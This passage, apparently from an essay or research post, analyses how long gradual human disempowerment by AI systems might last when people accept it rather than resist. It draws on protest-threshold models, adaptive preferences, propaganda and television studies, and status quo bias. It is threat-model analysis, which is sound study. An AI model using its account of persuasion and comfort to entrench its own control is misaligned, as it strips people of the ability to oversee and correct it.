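Disclosure would have little effect on the group in which seven approve, because they already know what they have given up and prefer things as they are. It may, however, end an arrangement that people had not noticed. The durability thesis treats endorsed and unnoticed disempowerment alike, but the reasoning behind it is stronger for endorsement. An unnoticed loss lasts at least until people learn of it, and possibly much longer if they decide that they don't mind. If seven of the ten had reacted that way, at most three would have come out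 against the arrangement after disclosure.

The example depends on the numbers chosen. If one person's threshold among the coerced ten is raised from 2 to 3, the thresholds after the setback are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, so one person walks out and nobody follows. That is a smaller protest than the one in the contented group. A gap like this can keep a coerced population quiet through many such shocks, even though everyone in it wants change. The two groups differ in how large a protest could become, which is ten people among the coerced and only three among the contented, however often the police falter. Kuran reached a similar result in a case where only about a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, leaned towards the opposition. Even when the support that people needed to see before joining fell dramatically, public opposition rose from nothing to just 5%.

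### How long is long

If acceptance makes reversal less likely, how much longer a loss of control lasts depends on how far the yearly chance of reversal falls. If that chance is a constant p, the probability that the loss lasts at least n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a yearly chance of 5%, which might represent coerced disempowerment, with one of 0.5%, which might represent endorsed disempowerment. Both rates are illustrative and not based on data.

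| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |

On average, people would wait 20 years to regain control at the higher rate and 200 years at the lower. This difference matters a great deal over a century but hardly at all over a thousand years, by which time people would almost certainly have regained control in either case. One loss of control can therefore last far longer than another and still fall far short of the permanence that Ord's unrecoverable dystopia requires.

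A loss of control has a real chance of lasting forever only if the yearly chance of reversal keeps falling fast enough. If that chance started at 5% and shrank by a tenth of its value each year, the chance that people never regained control would be about 60%. La Boétie's account of custom suggests one way the yearly chance might fall, since each generation would have fewer people who remembered anything else. It could also rise if acceptance were not renewed in the next generation, in which case acceptance would only have delayed a reversal. For example, if the yearly chance stayed at 0.5% for fifty years and then jumped to 5%, the chance of the loss lasting a century would drop from 61% to about 6%.

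A delay could still be decisive if people lost the means to take back control in the meantime. In that case, the 50-year column matters more than the 1,000-year column.

### Alternatives and divided elites

Premise 3 gives great weight to what people think of the system they live under. The political scientist Adam Przeworski gave it less, arguing in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* that a loss of legitimacy is not enough to bring down an authoritarian regime. He is usually cited for the broader view that a regime's stability depends on whether its subjects have an organised alternative, rather than whether they think it legitimate. If so, people's feelings about a government would explain little about how long it lasts. They might live under a hated government for generations because they had nothing to replace it with, and leave a popular one as soon as something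 better was on offer.

Some of the evidence Kuran cites points the same way. Snyder and Tilly found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was unrelated to mass discontent. Gordon Tullock remarked in 1987 that horrendously inefficient regimes, such as those of Albania and North Korea, tend to survive indefinitely while their elites stay united. North Korea's regime has lasted, but Albania's communists lost power in 1992.

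The best reply to Przeworski's objection is that acceptance affects whether an alternative exists. It is people who want a different government who start underground parties, keep in touch with exiles and draft constitutions in secret. Few people in a contented society will spend their lives on such work, and nobody will do it to recover a power that nobody knows is missing. Legitimacy also involves a comparison. According to an essay at Zócalo Public Square, citizens of a democracy may not love their system but need to see it as better than any alternative they can imagine. Przeworski's objection therefore narrows the thesis without refuting it. The thesis then applies only to people who would keep rule by AI systems even after seeing a good alternative.

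Przeworski also explained how a regime can start to break up from the inside. Suppose a reform needs the backing of at least k members of the ruling group to succeed. A member who backs it when too few others do can expect very unpleasant consequences, but so can one who stays loyal when k others back it. Each member's choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, and their behaviour may change suddenly even if their interests stay the same. A founding leader's approaching death, an economic crisis, foreign pressure or a rumour that somebody is about to move can each act as the signal. None of these requires the public to want change, so a ruling group could split even in a contented country.

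It is less clear whether such a split would return control to the population. Przeworski argues that the first critical step towards democracy comes when some members of the ruling group look for support outside it. In a contented society, they would find few people willing to take risks for them. There would also be no mass unrest, which he counts among the signals that can divide a regime. And in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no ruling group whose division would give people a chance to regain control.

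A split may also replace one set of rulers with another. The Shah fell, but Iranians did not gain the influence that many of them had marched for. Kuran notes that the new regime executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. The thesis concerns how often people regain control, which they may not do when a dictator falls. Anyone who counts every fallen dictatorship as a case of regained control will overestimate how often people reverse coerced disempowerment, and so will overestimate how much longer a loss of control lasts when people accept it. Even the sudden collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 does not settle how large that difference is.

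### What a committed minority can do

An experiment is also relevant to the three protesters whom nobody joined. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a small group can overturn an established convention. They paid ten groups of twenty people to agree on a linguistic norm, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. Once a norm had taken hold, confederates of the researchers, who made up a different proportion of each group, tried to replace it. Minorities that reached a critical size consistently overturned the norm. The researchers' summary for Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, puts that size at about 25%, compared with the 51% that classical stability analysis suggests.

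Three in ten is more than a quarter, so if loss of control worked like the convention in the laboratory, the three protesters would have won over everybody else. A large majority in favour of AI rule would then not protect it against a determined minority. Centola and colleagues expected the critical size to vary with the setting, so a quarter is not a general law, but any tipping point well below half would count against the thesis.

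The participants in the experiment earned money by agreeing with each other, and had no reason to prefer one norm to another except that other people were using it. Someone who approves of an AI administration, however, may like it for its own sake, because the hospital has no waiting list and her income has doubled. She would then lose something if the minority won, even if all her neighbours had joined it. She fits Granovetter's category of people who never join better than anyone in the experiment did.

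Not everyone who supports an arrangement is like her, though. Gerschewski distinguishes true believers, who favour a regime, from conformists, who have no strong view and go along with it, and opportunists, who oppose it but pretend to support it. Suppose only two of the seven contented people are true believers and the other five are conformists who will join any protest of three or more people. When the three dissidents come out, the five follow, and eight of the ten are protesting. Two populations could therefore give identical answers to the question "Are you satisfied with the present system?" but differ greatly in how many people would join a protest.

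Kuran's model suggests that even real supporters may not hold out. In the example where public opposition rose to only 5%, it could still have jumped further. If people had expected more than a quarter of the population to side with the opposition, everybody would eventually have done so, including those who privately preferred the government. They would have joined for the company and the rewards, or to avoid being on the losing side. Many of the Shah's supporters changed sides when he seemed likely to lose, although some held out at great risk even after he had gone. The seven people who never join are therefore an extreme case. It is more realistic to say that people who approve have high thresholds, so a movement needs more momentum to reach them.

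Defenders of the thesis can answer that the researchers supplied the committed minority in the experiment, and that these confederates never wavered, lost their jobs or went to prison. No such minority can form against a loss of control that nobody has noticed, and one may form but stay at 2% or 3% if most people like the loss of control.

This reply leaves premise 4 open to an objection, because acceptance also makes it safer for a minority to organise. A government that doesn't need secret police may leave its critics free to publish, raise money and stand for election. They could spend decades persuading people one at a time. If open persuasion often succeeds, it could be the extra cause of reversal that premise 4 rules out. On the other hand, these critics lack one advantage that protesters have under a feared government, where a hundred people in a square may show thousands of onlookers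 that their private opinions are common. If everyone already says what they think, there is no hidden majority for a protest to reveal.

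## How wants come to fit a loss of control

The ten-person example assumed that seven people approved of the AI administration, but the durability thesis needs to explain how people come to want, or at least not to mind, an arrangement that leaves them without influence. People may scale down their wants to what they can get, those in power may shape what people want, or new generations may grow up knowing nothing else. How long a loss of control lasts depends partly on which of these happened, because some kinds of acceptance survive a change of circumstances better than others.

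### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard account of scaled-down wants in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, so the fox relieves the tension by ceasing to want the grapes. Elster stressed that the fox does not notice this change in himself. Unlike a Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want less, the fox sincerely believes that the grapes are not worth having.

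Elster also separated adaptive preferences from preferences learned through experience. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will usually keep preferring it wherever she lives. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change, so the fox would probably find the grapes sweet again if he had a ladder. Acceptance of this kind is stable only while people believe the alternative is out of reach.

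Deprivation does not always lower people's wants, and some people want a thing more because they cannot have it. In later work, Elster paired this "forbidden fruit" mechanism with "sour grapes" as mechanisms that we can recognise after the event but often cannot predict.

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against judging people's welfare by how satisfied they are. A landless labourer may take pleasure in small mercies because larger hopes would only bring disappointment, and so score well on a survey of satisfaction. Sen's best-known evidence, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), comes from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. He reported that 48.5% of widowers there described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Indifferent health is harder to judge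 objectively than definite illness, and 45.6% of widowers but no widows reported it. The figures appear to come from Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

The survey recorded how people described their health, not what they wanted. The widows may have stopped noticing their ailments, as Sen's argument requires, or they may have noticed and thought it improper or useless to complain. A figure of exactly zero also raises doubts about how the interviewers asked the question and who else was in the room. If the widows were keeping quiet, their answers were closer to preference falsification than to adaptation.

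The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew a similar lesson in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water, yet apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concluded that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, because what they say they want may reflect what they have been denied. Her example also suggests that people who have scaled down their wants can quickly come to want more through discussion, even if they have known no other life.

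### Bargains that look like contentment

The philosopher Serene Khader objected in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that outsiders often see adapted wants where people are making sensible bargains. A woman who gives her husband the best food and eats what is left may know that she is hungry and deserves better. But if his goodwill is her only security in old age, she may go hungry because she values that security more, and it would be wrong to infer that she doesn't value food. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti had earlier called such trades bargaining with patriarchy.

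Khader kept the idea of adaptive preferences, but only for preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. She argued that even then the distortion is usually limited to some parts of life. Someone may undervalue her own schooling and still have clear and forceful views about her wages.

Such a bargain is resigned acceptance, since the woman would stop going hungry as soon as she had a pension, even though her wants had not changed. The same may be true of people who let AI systems run their working lives because they would otherwise lose their jobs.

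### Power over what people want

People's wants can be shaped by someone who gains from the change. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes argued that this is a form of power, and perhaps the most effective one. Suppose a steel company wants to go on polluting a town. It may defeat the residents in an open council vote, which is the kind of power that political scientists such as Robert Dahl had studied. It may instead keep pollution off the council's agenda, as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had pointed out. Or it may influence the residents' beliefs and wants so that they never think of the smoke as a grievance, which Lukes called the third dimension of power. This leaves no conflict to observe, so it resembles genuine agreement.

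To show that power explains why something did not happen, Lukes looked for evidence of what people would otherwise have done. He relied on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. The company did little openly to prevent a law. But the people of Gary may have minded the smoke and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. If so, their silence was a bargain of the kind Khader describes.

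Elster also argued that rulers can benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it, because oppressed people may invent their own reasons for accepting their position. This distinction matters in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people could become content without anyone planning it.

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa, a student of Lukes's, looked for the third dimension of power in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company bought most of the valley's land in the late nineteenth century for its coal. The coal made others rich while the valley's people stayed poor, yet for long periods they hardly protested. To find out why, Gaventa traced almost a century of the valley's history, paying special attention to times when the powerful lost some of their control.

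He found that the three dimensions of power built on one another. Miners who went on strike in the early 1930s faced evictions, hunger and armed guards, and lost. After enough defeats, people stopped raising demands that they expected to lose. Over time this became a habit, and eventually the company's position seemed natural to them and they blamed themselves for their poverty. Many miners stayed loyal to a corrupt union leadership even when a reformer challenged it. But in the 1970s, when outside support arrived and the company looked less invincible, residents formed community organisations and challenged the low taxes the company paid on its land.

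Gaventa's account gives some support to the idea that a loss of control lasts longer when people accept it or fail to notice it, because people in the valley stayed quiet after the violence that had helped to silence them ended. It also makes it hard to separate force sharply from shaped wants, since people in Clear Fork had learned from force what not to want. The later protests make it unclear how deeply they had learned this. Subordinates often voice dissent only in private, so residents who seemed to accept the company's control may have been waiting for a better chance to resist.

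### A new politics textbook in China

Studies of a single town or valley cannot easily separate the effect of deliberate persuasion from everything else that happened there. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) came much closer to doing so. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school textbooks with the stated aim of forming "a correct worldview" in students. The new politics textbooks stressed that the government acts under the rule of law, distinguished orderly from disorderly political participation, and warned that markets left to themselves cause instability.

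Provinces adopted the books in different years, and only for students who were just entering high school. Two students from the same province who started school a year apart might therefore have studied entirely different material. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They estimated the effect of the new books with the equation

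y = γ(cohort) + δ(province) + β × New + ε,

where y is a student's attitude, γ and δ remove lasting differences between year groups and between provinces, and New is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the rest. The remaining difference, β, is the effect of the curriculum.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. On the questions where the books made a clear difference, attitudes moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of students who held the intended view after using the new books, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20%.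 An earlier study had estimated a rate of 3–8% for the American television channel Fox News.

These students had probably changed their minds and were not just repeating the right answers. They gave a wide range of answers, including unflattering ones, and those who had used the new books trusted banks, foreign investors and people in general no more than the others did. The effect was similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered less. It was also no weaker among students who followed foreign media, which suggests that access to other views is not enough to protect people.

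The books did not achieve everything the government wanted. They had no clear effect on national identity, and concern for the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all. Political behaviour did not change significantly either, although students have few chances to act politically. To estimate possible later effects, the researchers used a survey of the wider population, in which 3% of people had recently attended a demonstration. Among educated respondents, each extra standard deviation of trust in local government was associated with a 2-percentage-point lower chance of having attended one. The new books raised this trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would imply a fall of half a percentage point, or roughly a sixth, in attendance. This estimate assumes that trust makes people less likely to demonstrate, which the survey cannot establish.

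The result most relevant to the durability thesis is also the least secure. In the main survey, students who had used the new books were more doubtful that ordinary people can judge their leaders and should choose them. That is a change in how much control people want, not just in their opinion of those who have it. But when the researchers recruited 347 more students in the dormitories, the results on this point were quite different, though most of the other effects were in the same direction as before.

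### What East Germans went on wanting

La Boétie thought that people born into servitude would not miss freedom. The division of Germany offers a partial test of how a regime shapes the wants of people who grow up under it. East Germans lived under communism until 1990, when they joined the Federal Republic and very quickly adopted its institutions. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared them with West Germans, using surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people in need of care.

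East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after the researchers allowed for income, employment and other circumstances. But the gap was closing, and if it kept closing at the same rate, it would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about a third of the change to older people dying and younger ones coming of age, and two-thirds to individuals changing their minds.

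That forecast proved optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added a survey from 2017. In 1997 East Germans had been between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question. Twenty years later the gap had shrunk by between 4.4 and 11.5 points, and most of that narrowing had happened early. On support for the sick, the gap narrowed by only 1.5 points between 2002 and 2017, leaving 9.8 points. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close, though this figure mainly shows how little was still changing. Among the 2,327 people who answered all three surveys, there was no significant convergence after 2002. West Germans had also moved towards the state, so East Germans were not simply moving towards a fixed Western norm.

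Parents seem to have passed on some of the difference. Among people born in the 1990s, who had never lived under communism, those with an Eastern parent were more likely to favour the state on two of the five questions. Being born in the East had no measurable effect.

The German results on age fit La Boétie's theory less well. He expected attachment to a regime to grow as the generation that remembered something else died out. But the gap between East and West was widest among people born before 1946, many of whom could remember life before the communist state, and smaller among those who had known nothing else. How long people had lived under the system seems to have mattered more than whether they could compare it with another.

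East Germans continued to want state support, but not rule by the Communist Party. In 1997, even those who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. *How to explain the German East–West divide* reports that East and West Germans no longer differ on whether democracy is legitimate in general, though Easterners are less satisfied with how it works. Heineck and Süssmuth (2010) found that attitudes to risk had converged completely, while trust and beliefs about fairness had not.

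Some of the gap may also come from what happened after communism. The first of these surveys took place seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had lost their jobs. Allowing for regional unemployment narrows the gap but does not remove it.

The German evidence suggests that wants formed under a regime can persist for decades, but that they can also fade, at least partly, once the regime stops shaping them. They faded in a country where new parties, schools and employers all rewarded different attitudes. If a society lost control and did not regain it, the shaping would continue, and people would have less reason to change what they want.

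### Do the disadvantaged defend the order?

If people's wants readily adjusted to their position, we might expect strong support for a social order even among the people who fare worst under it. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the order they live under as fair, as well as to think well of themselves and their group. Depending on an unjust arrangement that one cannot escape is distressing, and believing it is just relieves the distress.

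For people at the bottom, this motive conflicts with their own interests. Jost and other colleagues argued in 2003 that such people may resolve the conflict by defending the system even more strongly than its beneficiaries do. If this were generally true, it would strongly support the durability thesis, because the people with the most reason to reverse a loss of control would be the least likely to try.

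Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the prediction on survey answers from 151,794 people in the United States and around the world. In most cases the average effect was practically zero or the opposite of the prediction. Brandt also checked whether a country's inequality or civil liberties made the predicted pattern appear, and found weak, null or contrary evidence. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who rated their own status higher thought the system more legitimate, though the size of the difference varied.

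Defenders of the theory reply that disadvantaged people justify the particular hierarchy that holds them back, which questions about government in general would miss. In New Zealand, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents did rate relations between ethnic groups as fairer than respondents of European descent did. But they were no more supportive of the political system as a whole, and Māori supported it least. Defenders also cite experiments in which people saw a system as more legitimate when they felt dependent on it. That could matter for people who rely on AI systems for their income and medical care, but it doesn't restore the theory's general prediction.

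People who appear to support a system may not support it as it is. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance (2013)* found that Americans of all ranks endorsed their system's ideals more to promote an ideal society than to defend the existing one. Low-status people were more likely to see that the country fell short of its ideals, and to want policies to reduce its hierarchies. Someone who agrees that hard work should bring success may therefore be criticising a society in which it does not.

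The prediction that disadvantaged people support the system more strongly than advantaged people do has failed as a general rule, but many disadvantaged people do support it. In some surveys, people at the bottom regarded the system as about as legitimate as people at the top did. Such support may be enough to keep an order stable even if it is no stronger among the poor. These surveys do not show whether the support comes from a need to justify the system, from habit or from satisfaction with the benefits it provides.

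### How much force shaped wants can replace

East Germany's rulers controlled schools, newspapers and television for forty years and influenced what people wanted, but they still needed force. According to Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, about three million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. Only slightly more than 600,000 left between then and the end of 1988. Many of the early migrants were looking for higher incomes or joining their families, but the wall kept most of the others from following them.

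China also combines persuasion with coercion. Cantoni and colleagues cite research showing that its censors tolerate a good deal of online criticism but silence speech that might lead to collective action. The textbooks reduce the number of people who object, and the censors make it harder for the rest to find one another. The curriculum study suggests that persuasion alone could not win over most opponents. If ten people opposed a government, a persuasion rate of 8% would win over fewer than one of them and 20% would win over two, far short of the seven who approved in the ten-person example.

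A few converts can still greatly reduce the force a government needs. Take the ten coerced people again, who all protested once the police grew weaker and their thresholds ran from 0 to 9. Suppose the government has won over one of them, who will now never join. If that person's threshold was 1, the protest stops at one person, and if it was 5, it stops at five. With one convert picked at random, the protest reaches 4.5 people on average instead of ten. Protests in real populations are harder to stop this way, because many people share each threshold and can take a convert's place. But the example shows why a government might value a textbook that changes few minds, and AI persuasion tailored to each listener might change more minds.

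Shaping what people want therefore seems to work better at reducing the need for force than at replacing it. The evidence is weakest for the case most relevant to a gradual loss of control to AI, in which nobody tries to shape what people want and each generation gets used to the conditions it finds. The governments of China and East Germany both tried hard to influence their people, so neither case shows what habit would do by itself.

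East Germans also knew unusually well that people much like themselves were living differently, because most could watch West German television and many had relatives across the border. If people everywhere had lost control to AI systems, they would have no such neighbour to watch, and nothing would reverse the wants that Elster thought most likely to reverse.

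## Whether comfort removes the demand for control

A careful study found that West German television made East German viewers more content with their communist government, apparently because the programmes made their evenings more enjoyable. Many scholars had assumed that it undermined the government by showing viewers how much better people lived across the border. The finding suggests that comfort can lead people to accept their rulers without any change in values, since people who already have most of what they want may not ask who decides how they get it.

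### Good results and the right to decide

People can be satisfied with what a government delivers without thinking that it should be the one to decide. A woman may be delighted with a hospital run by AI systems and still believe that elected officials ought to run it. Her neighbour may believe that the systems have earned the job, even though his own operation went badly. We could tell these views apart by asking whom each person would choose if officials got exactly the same results. She would choose the officials, he would choose the systems, and a third patient, who cares only about the waiting list, would not mind either way. This third patient won't campaign against the AI administration while it works or defend it when it fails.

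Some people value control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that a large majority of laboratory participants valued making a decision themselves, apart from any money it could earn them. Voters may care less about control than these participants did, because each voter has only a tiny share of control over a large decision, while each participant had full control over a small one.

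Alexis de Tocqueville doubted that people would keep wanting control once they were comfortable. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he pictured equal citizens, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures, living under a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It looks after their security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, it tries to keep them children. It seldom forces anyone to do anything, but it restricts people with small, complicated rules until they lose the habit of acting for themselves.

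The citizens in Tocqueville's picture of comfortable servitude still vote. They want both to be free and to be led, so they leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master. Tocqueville expected people who had given up running their own affairs to be bad at choosing those who would run them. He called a constitution that was republican at the top and monarchical everywhere else a short-lived monster, and predicted that its people would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. His account thus supports the claim that an accepted loss of control lasts longer less than it first seems to, although submission to a single master would be a deeper loss of control.

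Przeworski argued in *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985) that workers accept an economy in which owners keep the profits and decide how to invest them, as long as the workers can expect part of today's profits to come back to them later as higher wages. Suppose a company makes a profit of £10 million. Its workers could fight for the whole sum, but the owners would then have nothing to invest and wages would stagnate. If the workers expect investment to raise their pay enough over the next few years, they do better by leaving the owners most of the money. They can consent without believing that the owners deserve to decide. This kind of consent needs constant renewal, and it ends when workers stop expecting to gain.

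Przeworski also explained why people might keep to the bargain even if a better system were available. If changing the system means several years of lower income, people who care about their standard of living may reject the change even if it would eventually make them better off. People living well under an AI administration would face the same problem if officials needed ten years to learn how to run hospitals again.

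### What West German television did

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a gap in the reach of West German television. Its broadcasts reached most of East Germany, but hills and distance from the transmitters kept them out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east. Between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, an East German institute surveyed 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts, where 65% watched it every day.

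A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers could mislead, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared people according to where they lived. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect = (support outside Dresden − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching outside Dresden − share watching in Dresden).

The division is necessary because viewing depended on where people lived for only about 62% of respondents. Some people in Dresden managed to watch, and a few people elsewhere did not. If average support differed by 0.13 points between the two areas, for example, the effect on that 62% would be 0.13 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.21 points.

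This method works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of the country. The district did not stand out on measures such as housing, health care and pollution, and its vote for the communists in the fairly free 1946 elections was close to average. Few people can have moved for better reception, since East Germans moved between counties only about once in a lifetime.

The survey asked people how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that those in power acted in line with their views. West German television raised agreement by 0.15 to 0.26 points, depending on the statement and the method, roughly as if one viewer in five had moved up a step. Kern and Hainmueller put the average increase in support at 11–15%. Agreement also rose for the statement about those in power, which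 comes closest to measuring approval of who decides. More enjoyable evenings therefore seem to have improved people's opinion of how others governed them, so satisfaction and approval may be hard to separate in practice.

Kern and Hainmueller thought the main reason was entertainment. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and West German programmes offered an escape from queues and indoctrination. Viewers were about 0.4 points more satisfied with their leisure options on a five-point scale. The researchers also considered whether reports of unemployment and drug abuse had put viewers off the West. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

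People's behavior fits this explanation. East Germans who applied to emigrate could lose their jobs, so few applied lightly. In 1988 there were 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents in the Dresden district, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within Dresden, counties without reception had about 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. After residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials reported that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application, though they were pleading to keep the dish and so had a reason to exaggerate. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

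The survey covered only young people, and some may have hidden their views even though they put unsigned questionnaires into a sealed urn. It also did not ask whether viewers wanted more say in government. Whatever contentment television added did not prevent the regime's collapse within a year, so a moderate gain in contentment can evidently precede a sudden revolt. Television does not seem to have brought the regime down by spreading news of the protests either. Kern argued against that idea in a later article described in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), and Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, reported no evidence that the broadcasts played an important part in mobilising the protests.

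### Staying in the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and he used this to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. For the durability thesis, the question is instead whether people who were already comfortable inside would leave.

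Most people do refuse to enter. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 of them, or 84%, chose reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the question round. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and then asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results:

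| What students learned about their real life | Wanted to leave the machine | Wanted to stay |
|---|---|---|
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also points to risk aversion. The prison result is unsurprising, since almost anyone would prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is more relevant here, because half the students would have stayed in the illusion even though they were offered a luxurious real life.

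De Brigard's samples were small, with 24 students per scenario according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The 50% for Monaco therefore represents 12 people and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But the philosopher Basil Smith got a similar result from a more varied group in two countries. In his version, 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in a version of De Brigard's that stressed how different life outside would be.

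Smith also objected that De Brigard's students would have lost all their relationships by leaving. Weijers tested how much relationships matter by offering people a place in a machine. When their family and friends would remain outside, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept, compared with 68% of 101 people when their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Much of what people value about reality may therefore be the company of family and friends. This would help a comfortable arrangement last, because anyone who left by themselves would leave their friends behind.

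Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's scenarios make the machine the familiar option, which biases people towards staying. This bias matters for testing whether hedonism is true, but much less for the durability thesis, since people who had lived under AI systems for decades would also be used to them.

Rowland also suspected that many people who choose the machine care about reality but care about pleasure more. Weijers had described a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. About 55% of 82 students said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people said he should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises this study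 for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

If people feel about control as they seem to feel about reality, they value comfort more but would still want control back if they could stay just as comfortable. The comparison is imperfect because people who have lost control of their society still have real friends and real jobs or hobbies. A pill that makes people happier without changing what they perceive may be a closer parallel. When Hindriks and Douven offered such a pill instead of the experience machine, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.

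Smith's more basic objection was that people answering a questionnaire are not in the position of someone who really faces the choice. The encyclopedia replies that people judge more rationally when they are not under pressure. That may be true of judgements about value, but the durability thesis is about what people would do, and they might be frightened, homesick or furious when they faced the choice.

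### Two countries that each prefer what they have

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to find out whether people oppose a change only because it is a change. Suppose AI systems make 80% of a country's public decisions, and its people think reducing the share to 70% would be bad. If they also think raising it to 90% would be bad, they should explain why they believe 80% is about right. As LessWrong's *Reversal test* explains, only a few of the possible values can be the best ones, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were among them. People in a second country, where AI systems make 20% of the decisions, might reject 10% and 30% just as confidently.

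A little algebra shows how both populations can prefer what they have. Let H be the worth of the arrangement in which people make most decisions, M the worth of the one in which AI systems do, and b a bonus that people give to whatever they are used to. Then

people used to H keep it if H + b > M, and

people used to M keep it if M + b > H.

Both conditions hold whenever the difference between H and M is smaller than b. If H is 10, M is 12 and b is 3, people in the first country compare 13 with 12 and stay as they are, while people in the second compare 15 with 10 and also stay as they are. A referendum in either country would confirm the existing arrangement, so it could not show which arrangement was better.

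There is good evidence for such a bonus, though not in every kind of choice. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated a classic set of experiments and found strong support for the bias in choices about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the choice of a car's colour. The bonus can also be reasonable. Bostrom and Ord accepted that people may have good reasons to keep things as they are, and the cost of retraining thousands of officials would be one.

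The same bonus should also make people slow to hand over control at first. It protects the new arrangement only once they are used to it, which may happen through many steps that each seem too small to resist. People may get used to a police state too, but they dislike it, so the bonus must outweigh that dislike. If H is 10 and fear reduces the worth of M from 12 to 5, a bonus of 3 brings M only to 8, which is not enough to make people want to stay.

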